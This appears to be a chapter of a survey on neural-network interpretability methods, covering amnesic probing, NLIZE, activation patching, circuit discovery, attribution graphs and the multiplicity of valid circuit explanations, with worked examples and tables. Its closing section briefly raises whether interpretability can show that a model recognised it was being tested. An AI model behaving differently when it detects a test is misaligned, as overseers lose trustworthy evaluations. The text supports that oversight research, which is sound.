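For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h̃ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Every state changed this way has a dot product of 0 with w, so the probe can no longer tell the states apart. Another direction may still encode the property, so the researchers train a new probe and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a linear probe's accuracy is within about a percentage point of what always guessing the most common label would achieve.

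Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 units, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, it was right about 94% of the time, because in this test the input included the word it was predicting. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right, random directions | Words right, property removed |
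|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Removing information about broad parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's last step depended on something closely tied to parts of speech. A probe could also predict where phrases start, with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing each property. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the result for phrase starts shows that a model need not use the information a probe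 can read.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the hidden state. In another control, the researchers gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the output step. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations also destroyed other information.

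Later methods remove a property with less damage to the other information in the hidden states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the test with the word hidden from BERT, which predicts it correctly 57.0% of the time before anything is removed. Removing one property with the original method lowered accuracy to 17.0%, but the random control lowered it further, to 9.2%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used the property. With the two newer methods, removing the property lowered accuracy to 44.6% and 48.2%, while the random controls stayed above 56%. These drops are smaller, but random removal does not account for them.

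*LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of these methods, erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The effect on word prediction was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. But linear probes identify parts of speech best from earlier layers. So removing a property doesn't always affect predictions most at the layer where probes identify it best.

The model may still use a property even if erasing it has no effect. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of the information or another route through the network may make up for the loss. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

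### Changing inputs, alignments and labels in NLIZE

Liu and colleagues built NLIZE to let researchers make such changes by hand and see the result at once. The tool shows the decomposable attention model's prediction for a sentence pair as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each label. The user can change the words, the attention weights or the predicted label.

For the input, the tool replaces one noun or verb at a time with a synonym and runs the model on each variant. The stability of a prediction is

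number of variants with the original label / number of all variants

If 80 of 100 variants keep the label, the stability is 0.8. Liu and colleagues consider the score unreliable when there are fewer than ten variants. They calculated stability for the correct predictions in a development set of about 10,000 pairs and found that entailment predictions were much less stable than contradiction or neutral ones.

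They attribute part of this to the definition of entailment. A hypothesis must follow from the premise in every respect, so replacing one of its words with a slightly more specific one can break the entailment. For example, "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit" but not "A kid ate citrus". The stability score also counts these correct changes of answer as instability, so a low score does not by itself show that the model is fragile.

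One unstable pair described a child making a snowball in a pile of snow. When the tool changed "pile" to "heap" in the hypothesis, the prediction moved from entailment to neutral. The attention weights did not match "heap" with "pile", so a researcher edited them to restore the match. The edit moved the prediction only to the border between the two labels. Poor alignment was evidently part of the problem, but the embeddings or the encoder may also have failed to represent the two words as similar.

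Liu and colleagues give a clearer example in the companion paper, with the premise "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis "A woman is drinking green tea". The correct label is neutral, because the tea might be black, but the model predicted entailment. Its attention matched the two occurrences of "green", although one describes a jacket and the other tea. The basic model encodes each word separately, so both occurrences have the same vector, which contains no information about the noun being described.

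Suppose the premise word "green" has these attention weights on the hypothesis:

| | A | woman | is | drinking | green | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After the edit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

The user sets the weight between the two occurrences of "green" to zero, and the tool divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.20. The comparison network G now receives "green" paired mostly with "tea" instead of "green", so the two sentences no longer seem to agree on this point. In Liu and colleagues' example, this deletion changed the prediction from entailment to neutral.

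The edit is better evidence than an attention map because it showed that, for this pair, the answer depended on the alignment between the two words. An attention map would only have shown that they were aligned. Liu and colleagues did not report what happens when a user deletes a correct alignment, such as the one between the two occurrences of "woman". If that also produced "neutral", the model might be responding to any missing alignment.

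The third kind of change starts from the label. When the model is wrong, the user drags the point to the correct corner, and the tool looks for new parameters W' that minimise

C J(W') + ‖W' − W_o‖

J is the error with respect to the new label, W_o stands for the original parameters, and C sets how much weight the new label gets relative to keeping the changes small. The user can allow changes in any combination of the three stages, which gives seven possibilities. The tool then shows how far the parameters in each stage moved.

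Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on a sentence pair that the model had mislabelled as entailment instead of neutral. Allowing changes in any combination of stages produced a confident "neutral", except when only the attention stage could change. The experts they worked with suggested that attention combines the meanings of words but doesn't create new ones. The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the result, because changing only the encoder could correct the error, even though the encoder in Parikh and colleagues' design has fewer parameters than the attention network.

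But this was a single pair, and in the green-tea example a change to the attention weights was enough. Also, a stage that can correct an error did not necessarily cause it. For example, a classifier could learn to compensate for a poor embedding of "heap".

Liu and colleagues evaluated the tool by having five doctoral-level students who worked on language processing try it for 30 minutes each. Most of them found it useful for refining their questions and spotting problems. One found a pair that the model still got wrong after he corrected the alignment. Some thought the tool gave too little guidance to people who didn't know the model well. The study collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether the users' explanations of the model were correct.

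### Activation patching, step by step

The NLIZE edits rely on a matrix of word alignments that a person can correct. In a transformer, researchers usually can't tell what a hidden state should be, so they use activation patching, which replaces the state with one from another run of the same model.

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Let M be the score the model gives to "Paris" minus the score it gives to "Rome". Suppose M is 4 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. The procedure is:

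1. Run the model on the Italy prompt and save all its hidden states.
2. Run it on the France prompt, but at one layer and one position, replace the hidden state with the one saved from the Italy prompt.
3. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record M.
4. Repeat this for the other positions and layers.

The effect of a patch is the original M minus the new one. Dividing it by the full difference between the two prompts, which is 7, gives the share of the difference that the patch accounts for. The results might look like this:

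| Layer | Patched position | M after the patch | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Country | −2.6 | 94% |
| 5 | "is" | 3.9 | 1% |
| 20 | Country | 3.9 | 1% |
| 20 | "is" | −2.8 | 97% |

At layer 5, the answer depends on the state at the country's name. By layer 20, it depends on the state at "is", where the model predicts the next word. Between these layers, attention must have carried information about the country from its name to "is". A probe might still read "France" from the state at the country's name in layer 20, but the patch shows that the answer no longer depends much on that state.

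The two prompts should match token by token so that each patch replaces a state with its counterpart. If the second prompt were "The capital of the Netherlands is", its fourth token would be "the". Patching position 4 would then replace the state for "France" with the state for "the", and every later token would be misaligned too. A country name that the tokenizer splits into two pieces causes the same problem.

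Matching prompts also make the result easier to interpret, because only the country differs. But patching them can't find components that do the same thing for both prompts. A component that detects the word "capital" would be essential to the answer, but patching it would change nothing. To find it, researchers would need a different pair, such as one that replaces "capital" with "language".

Researchers sometimes set the state to zero or to its average over many texts instead of taking one from a second prompt. This has the same problem as deleting a word, because the model may never have received such a state in training. A patched state comes from a real text, but its combination with the states around it may not occur in any real text.

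Patching can also test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that swap only the part of a hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes accordingly. This complements amnesic probing, which tests what happens when that information is removed.

### From single patches to circuits

Patching one state locates information but doesn't show how components work together. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged. Researchers can use it to look for the circuit that performs a task.

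The survey describes a circuit that two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks use to continue repeated text. Suppose the text is "the red fox saw the red". A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the state at "fox" indicates that "red" came before it. At the second "red", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to "fox" because it followed the earlier "red", and raises the score of "fox" as the next token. Researchers have found that removing induction heads impairs the model's ability to use patterns from earlier in the text. In larger models, the mechanism is more complicated.

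Finding such a circuit by hand is slow. An automatic method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, testing each connection and discarding those whose effect is below a threshold. It needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects at once from

∂M/∂h · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

Here h_clean and h_corrupt are the activations a connection carries for the original and altered prompts. Computing the estimate takes two forward runs and one backward run. HotFlip applies the same estimate to word swaps rather than hidden activations, and in both cases it can be far off if the slope changes between the two values.

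Researchers then test whether the circuit is necessary by replacing the activations inside it, and whether it is sufficient by replacing all activations outside it. Suppose the performance measure M is 4 for the full model, 1 with the circuit disabled, and 2.8 with only the circuit intact. Disabling the circuit removes 75% of the performance, and the circuit alone retains 70%.

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They cite no source for this range, so it should count as a rough estimate. They add that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases or act as back-ups. A circuit that works well on ordinary prompts could therefore miss what the model does on the unusual prompts that worry safety researchers.

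### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and feed-forward networks are hard to interpret as parts of a circuit because each does many things. Circuit Tracer (Ameisen et al., 2025) therefore works with learned features like those of a sparse autoencoder. It replaces the model's feed-forward networks with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input using features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones.

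For one prompt, the method draws a graph of the active features and their influence on one another. If a source feature affects a target feature through a single layer, the strength of the link is

A = z (v_in · J v_out)

The source feature has activation z and adds the vector v_out to the residual stream. J describes how a change at that point reaches the input of the target feature's layer, and v_in is the direction the target feature responds to. With z = 2, v_out = (1, 0.5), v_in = (0.5, 1) and a J that leaves vectors unchanged, the strength is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. If the source feature writes to several layers, the method adds up the contributions.

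Anthropic's researchers used such graphs in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the line. They also found circuits for addition and for concepts that several languages share. A similar trace later confirmed that Claude Opus 4.6 had precomputed the answer 491.

A graph may cover only part of the model's computation because the transcoders only approximate the original feed-forward networks. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show what a head passed from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. Even for one prompt, the full graph can be so large that researchers have to prune it or group its features before they can read it. The Anthropic researchers concluded that a faithful description of the model would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph.

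### Many circuits for one small network

More than one circuit can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate results, "A or B" and "A and B", are both 1, while the second method's, "A without B" and "B without A", are both 0. A complete explanation of the network should show which method it uses and where.

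The researchers first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation to each of its units, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

This can happen with a single unit. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes "A or B" if we count activations above 0.3 as "true", and "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 0.7, so both readings fit all its activations.

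They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with interchange interventions, a form of patching that tests a specific hypothesis. Suppose we think a model calculates 2 + 3 + 4 by adding the first two numbers and then the third. We take the states that we believe hold the first sum and replace them with the same states from the model's run on 1 + 6 + 5, where the first sum is 7. If we are right, the model should now answer 7 + 4 = 11. Interchange accuracy is the share of these exchanges that give the predicted answer.

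Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for the XOR network and found 159 ways to map them onto its units with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so a perfect score on this causal test did not show which one the network used.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

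Some of these numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect. The networks were also tiny and did very little. When the researchers trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding functions beyond four did not lower it significantly further. A language model must use its units for a vast number of tasks, which might rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales.

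### Mappings that fit an untrained network

Most researchers who use interchange interventions assume that the network represents each variable along a direction or in a flat subspace, so they will miss anything it represents in a more complicated way. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if researchers allow any mapping between an algorithm and a network, they can match almost any algorithm to any network, which makes the test meaningless. With non-linear mappings, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% even on untrained models with random parameters.

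This is possible because, if different inputs give different hidden states, a flexible enough mapping can itself recover the input from the state and calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires. To carry out an exchange, it can then construct a state that makes the network produce the desired answer. Similarly, the probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn the answers while relying little on ELMo.

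Barez and colleagues recommend testing probes against a baseline on random representations, which would also help with interchange interventions. If a mapping does equally well on an untrained network, its score is no evidence of what training produced. Allowing only linear mappings also prevents the trivial matches, but the explanation then depends on the assumption that the network represents its variables linearly.

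### Choosing between rival explanations

Several explanations can pass the same tests, and whether this matters depends on what the explanations are for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that patching can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model.

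This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's answer about capitals. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model recognised a test, because two explanations can predict the same answers but differ on whether it did.

Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter standards that might single out one explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit was not enough in their experiments. Another standard would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, and a third would require it to hold up under several different kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues add that a unique explanation may not always be attainable. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

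Researchers can always test rival explanations of a language model on another text, for which the explanations may predict different answers. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so once two explanations fit all four, new inputs can't help to choose between them. Gao and colleagues' explanation of the bracket circuit in a language model passed a test of this kind when it correctly predicted a mistake on very long lists, which any rival explanation would also have to predict.
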